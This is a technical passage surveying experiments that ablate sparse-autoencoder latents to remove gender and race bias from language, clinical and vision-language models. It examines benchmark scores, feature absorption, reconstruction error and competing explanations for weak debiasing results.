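A score of 0 means the ablation did not help, and 1 means the biased classifier became as accurate as one trained on balanced data. On this scale, SHIFT would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, on Pythia-70M. On Gemma-2-2B, it would score 0.30 without retraining and 1.00 with it. The benchmark does not retrain the classifier after the ablation, so a low score can mean that the ablation removed gender but also damaged the information about profession.

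*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) nevertheless describes the classifier as retrained after the ablation, and a score of 1 as perfect removal of the bias. Retraining could change a score greatly, given that Gemma-2-2B goes from 0.30 to 1.00. "Perfect removal" is too strong because the score measures how well the classifier predicts profession, and gender may still be present in the activations.

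SCR scores also don't always measure how well gender was removed. The table shows the best results Karvonen and colleagues got from any SAE in 2024. They trained each probe on a biased set, in which gender and profession matched perfectly, and tested it on a balanced one.

| Model and professions | Gender accuracy, before → after | Profession accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
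| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

On Pythia-70M, the probes relied heavily on gender, and ablating gender latents made the probes better at recognising professions. On Gemma-2-2B, the probes already relied mostly on profession, so there was little gender bias to remove. The researchers instead ablated the profession latents and measured the gain in gender accuracy. This is a reasonable way to test whether an SAE separates two concepts, but it doesn't directly show whether someone could remove gender from Gemma-2-2B.

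Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the companion test, needs no biased dataset. It trains one probe for each of several classes, ablates the latents most important to one class, and compares the damage:

TPP = drop in that class's accuracy − average drop in the other classes' accuracy

A high TPP score means the SAE keeps the classes in separate latents. In Bias in Bios, the classes are professions such as dentist and attorney, so TPP tests how well an SAE separates professions. These scores shouldn't count as evidence about gender latents.

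### How many latents to remove

*SAEBench* includes both tests and applies SCR to four pairs of professions: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. Another four pairs come from Amazon reviews, where the shortcut is whether a review is positive and the task is to identify the type of product. Chanin ran the tests five times each on two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. These are the average scores:

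| Latents ablated | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents | TPP, 16,000 latents | TPP, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The SCR scores combine the gender and review tasks. In a separate run on only the gender and profession pairs, ablating ten latents of the smaller SAE gave a score of about 0.21, compared with 0.29 for all eight pairs, so the gender task appears to be harder. When Chanin shuffled the SAE's decoder columns so that each latent had the wrong direction, the score on those pairs dropped to zero. The 0.21 is therefore a small but real effect of what the latents add.

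The scores keep rising until about 50 latents are ablated. If one latent held the whole unwanted concept, ablating that latent should bring most of the possible gain. In the smaller SAE, the scores fall after about 50 ablations, presumably because the test has begun to ablate latents that the classifier needs. The gradual rise fits feature splitting, but biographies also contain many separate cues to gender, such as pronouns, first names and women's colleges. If an SAE gave each cue its own latent, removing gender would take many ablations even without feature splitting.

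The larger SAE needs 20 latents to reach 0.26, while the smaller one reaches 0.29 with 10. It needs 50 to reach 0.35, while the smaller one reaches 0.36 with 20. This would happen if the larger SAE divided the same concepts among more latents. Two SAEs are weak evidence, since they may differ in sparsity as well as width, but *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al.) also found that larger SAEs score lower at a fixed number of latents for most SAE designs. To check whether this was because a fixed number is a smaller fraction of a larger SAE, the paper varied the number from 5 to 500. The decline persisted for most designs, and the paper suggests splitting or absorption as the cause.

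Chanin's audit gives reasons to be careful even with this. He trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features and compared their SCR scores with how well they recovered those features. With ten latents ablated, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. This may be because the test always ablates the same number of latents. If an SAE represents the shortcut with a single latent and the test ablates ten, the other nine ablations can only do harm. SCR and TPP can also decline while an SAE is still learning. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

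### Why the scores cannot isolate absorption

The attribution formula can find absorbing latents as well as ordinary ones. Suppose the gender probe points exactly along f₁ and one-fifth of all mentions of women use the word "mother". Without absorption, the "female" latent has an attribution of 1 and the "mother" latent has an attribution of 0, because the "mother" latent's decoder column contains no f₁. With full absorption, the "female" latent fires on only four-fifths of the mentions, so its attribution falls to 0.8 and the "mother" latent's rises to 0.2. A test that ablates two latents would choose both and remove all of the gender signal. The only sign of absorption would be the loss of information about motherhood, which a profession classifier may not need.

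If the same fifth of the mentions instead consisted of 100 equally common first names, each with its own absorbing latent, each of these latents would have an attribution of only 0.002 and could easily rank below latents that differ between men and women by chance. Ablating ten latents would then leave the latents for most of the names active, which would lower the SCR score. The score would be just as low if the "female" concept had split into one latent for general words and 100 for names, so it does not show whether the general latent should have fired on the names.

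Latents for occupations cause a different problem. If the "nurse" latent has absorbed part of the "female" direction, ablating it removes some gender information but also the information that the person is a nurse. Keeping it leaves the gender information in place, so either choice lowers the score. A person using SHIFT would presumably keep the latent, since "nurse" is clearly relevant to the task.

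One could test for absorption more directly by ablating only the "female" latent and measuring how much of f₁ remains on different words. According to the algebra, none should remain on "woman" and a share δ should remain on "mother". Like the gender version of the first-letter test, this would need short texts with a single mention, grouped by whether a pronoun, a relationship word or a name indicates gender.

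### Gender in the reconstruction error

Even a perfect choice of latents may not remove all of the gender, because the SAE does not reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. As in the first-letter experiments, SHIFT and SCR both add the error (the activation a minus its reconstruction â) back to the SAE's output. Zeroing latent i then gives

(â − fᵢdᵢ) + (a − â) = a − fᵢdᵢ

where fᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ its decoder column. The ablation subtracts only what the chosen latents added. If the reconstruction captures 90% of the gender direction on some word, the other 10% remains even after zeroing every latent in the SAE.

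Absorption can create such an error by itself. Let n be the direction for "nurse", and suppose that the "nurse" latent has absorbed a share δ of the "female" direction. It adds this share for every nurse, including the men. The proof's weights give the following results:

| | Female nurse | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Model's activation | n + f₁ | n |
| "Female" latent adds | (1 − δ)f₁ | 0 |
| "Nurse" latent adds | n + δf₁ | n + δf₁ |
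| Reconstruction error | 0 | −δf₁ |
| "Female" latent ablated, error added back | n + δf₁ | n |
| "Female" latent ablated, error left out | n + δf₁ | n + δf₁ |

The error term offsets the SAE's mistake about the male nurse, so when the researcher ablates the "female" latent and adds the error back, the two nurses still differ by δf₁. A classifier can still use this difference to tell the woman from the man. In the toy experiment where the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time, δ was about 0.3, which would leave almost a third of the original difference between female and male nurses.

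Leaving the error out makes the two nurses identical in this example, but both now look somewhat female. In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The errors evidently contain information the model uses, and some of it could concern gender.

The closest measurement comes from a test in *SAEBench* that edits facts about cities and Nobel laureates, including the laureates' gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the error back made the edits less effective and often lowered the overall score by about 0.02. This small effect covers six attributes, only one of which is gender. Training a gender probe on the errors alone would be a more direct test. If the probe did well, no choice of latents could fully remove gender from the classifier's input as long as the error stayed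 in.

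## Ablating race and gender latents in text generation

A classifier outputs a single label, but race or gender can influence any word a language model writes. Researchers have turned demographic latents up or down and examined the text the models then produced. Turning off one race latent greatly reduced a racial stereotype in invented patient descriptions, but turning off several barely changed clinical decisions. In another study, adjusting one particular set of latents nearly doubled the model's racial bias. Absorption is one of several possible explanations for some of these results.

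### Early steering experiments

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 of the millions of latents in an SAE on the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers added a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations, then scored the model's answers to BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Multiples between −5 and 5 left the model's general knowledge mostly intact, while multiples outside that range damaged it.

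Some effects were off target. One latent fires on discussions of gender bias. Raising its multiple from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the latent does not necessarily fire on text about age. A latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the text a latent fires on is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

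In an example from the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered versions with both "he" and "she". With the gender bias latent set to 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female field. At 12, it digressed to the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

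Latents for neutrality and for multiple perspectives did better and tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. But these experiments add a direction instead of removing one, so they can't show how much of a concept remains when researchers zero its latent.

### Turning the "Black latent" up

Since their "Black latent" also fires on incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police, Ahsan and Wallace wanted to know whether turning it up would make the model see a patient as violent. They gave the model 500 short hospital histories and asked it to state the patient's race and then say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Meanwhile, they raised the latent's activation z to

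z′ = z + α z_max

where z_max is the highest activation of any latent on that input and α is a small constant. They did the same with latents for white patients.

| Model | Latent turned up | Outputs that state this race | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Black | 100% | +51 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Black | 78% | +80 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | White | 80% | −1 point |
| Gemma-2-9B | White | 100% | +9 points |

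The model's explanations never gave race as a reason. In one example, it changed the race from "not mentioned" to African American and its answer from "no" to "yes", and then cited the patient's stress and anxiety.

The size of the effect may be overstated, because Ahsan and Wallace chose α on a separate set of 100 histories by looking for many "yes" answers and natural-sounding text. The white latents are a useful control, but they come from later layers because the candidates in the middle layer also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell". Still, these choices probably don't explain a difference of 50 points or more.

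Ablating a latent may not work even when steering with it has large effects. Steering adds the latent's direction on every input, whether or not the model was using it. Ablation sets the latent to zero, which removes only what it was already adding.

### Turning it off in invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace had the models write 500 short descriptions of imaginary patients for each of three conditions, with each description including the patient's race. They then ablated the Black latent by setting it to zero and repeated the task. For comparison, they left the latent unchanged and added an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The table shows the share of patients who were Black.

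| Condition | Model | Unchanged | With the instruction | Latent at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The ablation lowered the share by 34 points on average, and the instruction lowered it by 18. This is the best result for a single demographic latent in text generation, but the test was easy. Ahsan and Wallace chose these conditions because the latent fires strongly on them. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, a related study by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, found that models store gender in a few specific places and that overwriting the activations there also changes such descriptions.

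The model also writes the patient's race in this task. If the latent only makes the words "Black" and "African American" more likely, zeroing it will lower the share even if the model still associates cocaine with Black patients. One could check this by repeating the ablation with a condition that has no racial association. A similar fall there would mean the ablation had suppressed the words rather than the stereotype.

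Ahsan and Wallace also do not report a control in which the SAE reconstructs the activations with every latent left on, so some of the change might come from the reconstruction alone. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which always loses some information. Their SAEs were also trained on the base version of Gemma 2, while the version trained to follow instructions wrote the descriptions.

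### Turning it off in clinical decisions

Ahsan and Wallace then moved to tasks in which the model reads about a patient and answers "yes" or "no". Three tasks ask whether a hospital patient is at risk of a condition. The fourth, Q-Pain, asks whether to give a patient pain medication, and the correct answer is always yes. Each case comes in two versions, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient. In the hospital notes, the stated race is the only difference. The racial gap is

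gap = [logit("yes") − logit("no")] for the Black patient − the same for the white patient

This time they zeroed every middle-layer latent related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

| Task | Model | Gap before ablation | Reduction in the gap | Change in the answer's logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 0.15 | none | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.1% |
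| Pain medication | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | none | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 0.05 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | Gemma-2-9B | −0.20 | none | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant before the ablation. The larger model was less likely to give Black patients pain medication, while the smaller one was more likely to.

The last column shows how much the ablation shrank the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. These percentages are a poor measure of bias because race may account for only a small part of that difference. If the "yes" logit is 5 higher than the "no" logit and race contributes 0.15 to that difference, removing the influence of race completely would change the difference by only 3%. The gap between races is a better measure, and it fell by about a tenth for fibroids, by a sixth for gestational hypertension, and not at all for the other conditions.

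Ablating race latents in five consecutive layers worked no better. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model much more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is fairly localised in simple tasks but more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts in realistic ones. If that's right, removing race with an SAE would also damage the clinical concepts. Someone would have to check whether each clinical latent was partly a proxy for race, which is work the SAE was supposed to make unnecessary.

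### Names and professions

Shan and Mueller (EACL, March 2026) ablate far more latents and do not choose them by their descriptions. They give Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight professions and have it label each item with a gender or a race. Many names indicate a gender or race, so a model should be able to label them, but a profession indicates neither, so lopsided labels for professions reflect a stereotype. They aim to weaken the stereotypes without making the model worse at labeling names. Before any ablation, the model got the gender right for 87.3% of names and the race for 94.9%.

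For each profession, they measure bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's labels with a reference:

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of labels in category c, and R(c) is the reference share, which is equal across categories for both gender and race. The paper's normalised scores imply base-2 logarithms, so a profession scores 0 if its labels are evenly spread, 1 if they are always the same gender, and 2 if they are always the same race.

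Shan and Mueller select the top 100 latents in each layer, thousands across the model, ranked either by attribution (a latent's estimated effect on the model's label) or by correlation with the label. They zero these latents at the last token of each name or profession. The table shows the results for latents found on the name tasks.

| Latents ablated | Race of names, accuracy | Race bias for professions | Gender of names, accuracy | Gender bias for professions |
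|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Found by both | 95.1% | 1.784 | 87.5% | 0.688 |
| Attribution but not correlation | 93.1% | 0.615 | 88.1% | 0.638 |

Ablating the latents selected by attribution reduced race bias by 34.2% and gender bias by 6.1%, with little or no loss of accuracy on names. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition depend on separate mechanisms. The last row supports this conclusion, because excluding the latents that correlate with race or gender from the ablation made hardly any difference. Most of the improvement therefore came from latents that one wouldn't pick out as demographic.

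Ablating the latents found by both methods raised race bias by 96%, to 1.784 out of a possible 2, which means the model gave most professions the same race almost every time. For race, this was by far the worst way to choose latents, even though latents that both track race and affect the answer would seem the safest to ablate.

The gender result is weaker than it looks. Each profession appears only eight times in the test. Shan and Mueller report that the ablation left gender bias unchanged for nearly all of the 41 professions but reduced it by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 for both CEOs and supervisors. Those three reductions account for almost the whole change in the average. A reduction of 0.54 is what one gets when a profession goes from eight identical labels to seven of one gender and one of the other:

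1 − [1 + ⅞ log₂(⅞) + ⅛ log₂(⅛)] ≈ 0.54

The reduction for cooks matches one changed label out of seven valid ones, so the 6.1% may reflect about three changed answers out of 328.

The effect on race is broader but uneven. Bias fell for sheriffs (by 1.45), engineers (1.27), cashiers (1.09) and developers (0.99), but rose for janitors (0.36), sewers (0.31), carpenters (0.26) and counselors (0.16). An employer who used the ablated model for several kinds of job would reduce bias for some applicants and increase it for others. Shan and Mueller take this unevenness as a sign that the model stores racial stereotypes separately for each occupation.

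The bias measure is flawed because its reference gives each group an equal share, so a damaged model that labels professions at random would look unbiased. Good accuracy on names is some protection against this, but there were signs of damage. The attribution ablations raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the output is under another language model, by 30% on average. The increase was 70.5% with latents from the task of assigning genders to professions, but only 3.4% with the latents behind the 34.2% reduction in race bias. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* similarly reports that steering fine-tuned models away from stereotypes mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the overall score did not reveal.

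Winogender avoids this problem because its answers are either right or wrong. The model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to in each of 720 sentences, 240 of which go against the gender stereotype for the occupation. Ablating the attribution latents raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, which is a more convincing sign of reduced gender bias than the KL scores. But the other three selections reached between 78.3% and 78.9%, so it hardly mattered how the latents were chosen. Shan and Mueller should also have tested random latents, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) illustrates why. In one of its tasks, unrelated to demographics, zeroing nine selected latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing similarly active random sets left it at 93.6%.

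### Prior collapse

Shan and Mueller also had the model assign a level of education to each profession, with US labour statistics as the reference. On this task, ablating the latents selected by attribution raised the bias score by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969. Before the ablation, the model labelled teachers "Bachelor" 75% of the time and "Master" 25%. Afterwards, it always answered "Bachelor". For counselors, its answers went from 75% "Master" to 86% "Bachelor".

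Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse. The prior is the answer the model would give without information about the profession. To answer differently for a teacher and a counselor, the model needs information about how the two jobs differ, and the latents with the largest effect on its answer are the most likely to carry that information. Without those latents, the model defaults to the most common answer. The same may have happened with race when they ablated the latents found by both methods, but they don't report whether the model then assigned the same race to every profession.

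Ablating the correlated latents instead lowered education bias by 30.7% but raised race bias by 3%. The change in education levels was not an improvement for every job. Lawyers in the generated text went from always having a doctorate to having one 43% of the time, although American lawyers normally hold a professional doctorate.

The results also depended on word order and model size. When the model had to write the label before the item ("Asian – Ming" instead of "Ming – Asian"), every race ablation reduced accuracy on names and increased race bias. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, attribution reduced gender bias by about 24% but race bias by only 2.5% to 3.9%, the reverse of the pattern in the larger model. Gemma-2-2B recognised the race of only 61.8% of names, so its race results are hard to interpret.

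### Absorption and its rivals

Neither Ahsan and Wallace nor Shan and Mueller measured absorption. Their results can only make it more or less plausible.

In the clinical tasks, full absorption is unlikely where the note states the patient's race, because the Black latent fires on phrases like "African-American". By the middle layer, however, the model may have copied the patient's race to later words such as "hypertension". If the race latents don't fire there and a clinical latent carries the race direction, zeroing the race latents would not remove that direction. This would be a form of absorption, and it would look like the entanglement that Ahsan and Wallace describe. But most mentions of hypertension don't involve Black patients, and the extended proof predicts little absorption when two features co-occur so weakly.

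One of Shan and Mueller's results fits absorption better. They zeroed the latents that correlated most strongly with race on names, and the model still got the race of 95.2% of names right, so it must have gotten information about race from somewhere else. Latents for individual names could have provided it if they had absorbed the race direction. The ablation would have missed these latents, since a latent that fires on one name out of 400 can't correlate strongly with race overall. But the information could also have come from the SAE's reconstruction error or from the earlier tokens of longer names, because the ablation affected only the last token.

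*Beyond a Bag of Features* considered whether absorption explains why some latents stop firing when an adjective is added to a prompt. SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed broadly the same pattern as other SAEs, so absorption was at best part of the explanation. The study was not about demographics, but it is a reason not to assume absorption whenever a latent stops firing.

A model may rely on proxies for race or gender, which would remain after the demographic latents are ablated. Shan and Mueller favour a version of this explanation. Their top attribution latents respond to dates and numbers, programming syntax and scientific terminology. They interpret these as signs of formal language, which the model associates with competence and, through it, with certain groups. But their prompts contain no formal or informal prose to detect, since they all use the same template and differ only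 in the eight words listed. The latents for code and numbers may instead respond to the template's dashes and angle brackets. Ablating them would then disrupt how the model fills in a list, which would also explain the rise in perplexity.

Proxies alone can't explain the gap that remained in the hospital notes either, because the two versions of each note mention the same drugs, diagnoses and arrests. In the invented descriptions, by contrast, the model's only cue to race was the condition.

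A model might use separate mechanisms for race in different tasks, such as labeling a name and judging a patient, so latents found on one task would have little effect on another. The opposite results for race and education are consistent with this, as are the results from the reversed prompts. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) zeroed latents one at a time and measured the change in stereotyping. Depending on the SAEs, 6% to 18% of the latents had a stable effect across languages, but none did across categories of bias.

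The evidence that stereotypes have their own mechanism is less favourable. *GKnow* (2026) ablated neurons that appeared to serve gender stereotypes but not factual knowledge about gender, and this was not enough to change the model's final predictions. These were ordinary neurons, not SAE latents, but the result fits poorly with the clean separation that Shan and Mueller propose.

Later layers can make up for what an ablation removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this when a model recalled facts. Ablating one attention layer led another to contribute more, and later components that normally dampen the answer dampened it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of self-repair on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads, though it was incomplete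 and varied greatly between prompts. Part of it came from the model's final normalisation step. An ablation can shorten the activation vector, and rescaling the vector then amplifies what remains.

Nobody seems to have tested whether later layers compensate for ablating a race or gender latent. Ahsan and Wallace's ablation of race latents in five layers is weak evidence that they don't. If the layers just after the middle one had been restoring race, zeroing the race latents there too should have helped. But the layers after those five could still have compensated, and the zeroed latents may have been the wrong ones.

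A simpler possibility, which applies to all of these experiments, is that the wrong latents were chosen. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared what a probe at the end of a prompt implies about a latent with what ablating the latent does. In 213 of 548 cases with a non-negligible effect, the latent never fired at the position the probe read. A search confined to the last token of a name or profession could miss latents in the same way. There may also be no compact set of race latents to find, as the mortgage experiment suggested.

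### How to tell the explanations apart

The hospital notes from the clinical study would make a good test, because the two versions of each note differ only in the stated race. Researchers could zero the race latents and then train new probes to tell the versions apart, at every token and in every layer from the ablated one on. They would also need to check how much of the racial gap remained.

| Explanation | Race in the ablated layer | Race in later layers | Deciding observation |
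|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Still present | Still present | The race latents are silent or weak at some tokens, and removing only the race direction from other active latents closes the gap |
| Wrong or missing latents | Still present | Still present | The race direction is in race latents nobody selected, or in the reconstruction error |
| Recomputation | Absent | Present again | The gap closes when later components are held at the outputs they gave before the ablation |
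| Separate mechanisms | May be present or absent | May be present or absent | Ablating latents found on this task closes the gap, but ablating them does little on other tasks |

The paired notes hold proxies constant, so proxies need a different test. One such test would keep the stated race fixed and change the proxy, for example by replacing a history of cocaine use with one of alcohol use, and compare the model's answers before and after the ablation.

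The observation in the table's first row would be the strongest evidence for absorption. To look for it, researchers would remove the race direction from a suspected latent's decoder column and leave the rest of the latent unchanged, as in the experiment on the word "short". If a "hypertension" latent had absorbed part of "Black", this edit should shrink the gap between the two versions of a note without changing what the model infers from the hypertension. Zeroing the whole latent could not show this, because it would also remove the diagnosis. The question about uterine fibroids would be the best one to test first, because its gap of 0.51 is the largest of the five and the ablation removed only a tenth of it.

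## Debiasing vision-language and image-generation models

CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, turns each image and caption into a vector, called an embedding, and gives matching images and captions similar embeddings. When someone uses CLIP to search a photo collection for "a photo of a CEO", the search returns the photos whose embeddings are most similar to the query's, and most of them show men. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, have similar biases.

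Four methods use SAEs to reduce these biases, each based on a different assumption about how many latents hold an attribute. DeBiasLens, from *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026), switches off a single latent per demographic group. Sparse Embedding Modulation, from *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026), rescales every latent by a different amount. Select-and-Project, from *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025), uses 16 latents to find one gender direction, then removes that direction. SAE Debias, from *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, computes a separate gender direction for each profession.

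None of the four papers measures absorption, so what follows about its role is inference from how the methods work.

### One latent per group

DeBiasLens attaches an SAE to the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder, or both. The image SAE learns from FairFace, a set of face photos labelled by gender, age and race, and the text SAE from captions of photos of people. Training doesn't use the labels, but choosing the latents does. For each group, such as women, the method takes three steps:

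1. Keep the latents with a nonzero activation on at least 90% of the group's examples.
2. Discard those that also reach 90% in another group.
3. Choose the remaining latent with the highest average activation in the group.

To debias gender, the method sets the chosen "female" and "male" latents to zero. It then mixes the SAE's reconstruction v̂ with the original embedding v:

v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v

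An and colleagues use α = 0.6 in most experiments, so 40% of the original embedding stays in place.

Splitting or absorption could leave this method with no latent to choose. Suppose a general "female" latent does not fire on 400 of 1,000 photos of women, because a latent for long-haired women has absorbed its direction on 300 of them and a latent for elderly women has absorbed it on the other 100. The three latents fire on 60%, 30% and 10% of the photos, so none reaches 90%. The result would be the same if "female" had split into three latents with these shares.

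The second step might then let a less suitable latent pass, because it counts a latent that fires on 91% of women and 89% of men as a female latent. It would also miss partial absorption, since it counts any nonzero activation. In that case, zeroing the latent would remove only part of the gender direction.

An and colleagues found gender latents with this rule, so complete absorption can't have been widespread among the photos they used. But their SAEs may have been unusually favourable for finding such latents. They are small, with at most eight latents per embedding dimension, and the image SAE was trained only on faces, where gender is a major difference. They also use the Matryoshka design, which is meant to preserve general latents.

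### Max Skew and the choice of encoder

The main measure is Max Skew, which compares each group's share of the search results with the share it would have under equal representation:

Max Skew = largest value of ln(actual share / equal share) over all groups

An and colleagues use the top 1,000 photos and multiply the result by 100. For gender, 0 means an even split, and 33.5 means that about 70% of the photos show the same gender. The table gives gender skew for searches that name an occupation or an activity, on a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/16) and a larger one (ViT-L/14).

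| SAE attached to | ViT-B/16, occupations | ViT-B/16, activities | ViT-L/14, occupations | ViT-L/14, activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither encoder | 33.5 | 19.8 | 31.5 | 23.2 |
| Image encoder | 21.5 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Text encoder | 16.2 | 14.2 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
| Both | 19.4 | 18.0 | 25.1 | 19.9 |

Applying the SAE to the text encoder reduces the more common gender's share of the occupation results from about 70% to 59% on the smaller model, but only from about 69% to 66% on the larger one. For activities, the larger model becomes more biased. Debiasing both encoders never works as well as debiasing only the one that gives better results.

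An and colleagues suggest that the image encoder matters more in the larger model because that model takes images at a higher resolution. The two models also differ in size, so comparing them can't show whether resolution is the cause. Alternatively, the "male" text latent may not fire on a neutral query such as "A photo of a CEO", which contains no word for a man. A "CEO" latent may carry the association with men instead. Recording the "male" latent's activation on the 41 occupations in both models would help test this.

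### Random latents work as well for gender

An and colleagues also zeroed randomly chosen latents in the image SAE of ViT-B/16. These are the Max Skew scores with α = 1, which replaces the original embedding entirely:

| Latents set to zero | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

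The age and race latents clearly reduce their target biases. The gender latents do no better than random ones, even though gender skew in the unmodified model is around 20. Almost all of the improvement for gender must therefore come from replacing the embedding with the SAE's reconstruction. The result is similar at α = 0.6, where random latents give 14.1 and gender latents 13.9. An and colleagues report that zeroing gender latents in the text encoder reduces gender bias and has almost no effect on age bias.

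Zeroing age latents reduces gender skew more than zeroing gender latents does. Of the 25 age latents, 40% respond mainly to one gender. If a latent for elderly women had absorbed the "female" direction, zeroing it would remove gender information that the "female" latent doesn't carry. But leaving the gender-skewed age latents active raised gender skew by only 0.6%, so they probably explain little of the effect. An and colleagues attribute the effect to the correlation between age and gender in the photos.

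They also found that zeroing only the strongest latent per group worked about as well as zeroing all the latents that passed, except with an SAE trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. They conclude that a minimal intervention is enough. However, if random latents work equally well for gender in the image encoder, the number zeroed could hardly matter there.

Larger SAEs produced more qualifying latents, and with the main training datasets the bias scores improved as the SAE grew from two to eight latents per dimension. If absorption had worsened with size and limited the method, we would expect the scores to get worse. This is only weak evidence against absorption, because all of these SAEs are small and the control suggests that the gender improvement came from the reconstruction. An and colleagues also tested other values for the 90% threshold and call 10% optimal, although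 they use 90% elsewhere and report that the bias scores changed little. A threshold of 10% would let in many of the narrow latents that splitting produces.

The side effects depend on α. Debiasing the image encoder reduced accuracy on a simple test with ten kinds of object from 99.5% to 97.5% at α = 0.6 and to 59.1% at α = 1. An and colleagues also applied the method to InternVL2, a model that answers questions about images. The share of questions on which "yes" answers differed significantly between photos of men and women fell by 40–50%, but at α = 0.6 the model's score on a reasoning test also fell, from 537 to 478.

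### Rescaling every latent

Sparse Embedding Modulation changes only the text embedding of a query. Guimard and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 8.5 million image captions. For each query, they give every latent two scores between 0 and 1.

The content score C is the share of 328 neutral prompts on which the latent fires less strongly than on the query. For the bias score B, they take the latent's median activation over 20 prompts about women. They calculate how often this exceeds its activation on the neutral prompts and on the prompts about men, and keep the lower of the two shares. They do the same for men and use the higher of the two results. The new activation is

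h′ = Mh + (1 − M)m, where M = (1 + C − B)²

Here h is the latent's original activation and m is its median activation on the neutral prompts. A latent with C = 0.3 and B = 0.9 gets M = 0.16, so its activation mostly returns to its neutral level. If C and B are equal, its activation does not change.

This deals with some kinds of splitting, because several latents can have high bias scores at once. But the score is based on a median, so it can miss narrow latents. If a "mother" latent fires on 9 of the 20 prompts about women, its median activation is zero and so is its bias score.

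Absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose a "nurse" latent has absorbed part of the "female" direction, and the query is "a photo of a nurse". The latent is highly relevant to the query (C = 1) and does not fire on general prompts about women (B = 0), so M = 4. The method therefore multiplies the latent's activation by four, which also amplifies the absorbed gender direction. As with zeroing, rescaling this latent cannot remove the gender without also removing the occupation.

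Guimard and colleagues measured bias on FairFace and UTKFace, another set of labelled faces, using stereotyped searches such as "a photo of a criminal". The table gives the KL divergence between the groups' shares of the search results and their shares of the dataset, so lower is better. These scores are for the version that uses prompts about the groups but no paraphrases of the query.

| Test | ViT-B/16, before → after | ViT-L/14, before → after |
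|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | 0.139 → 0.097 | 0.114 → 0.097 |
| FairFace, race | 0.237 → 0.231 | 0.244 → 0.194 |
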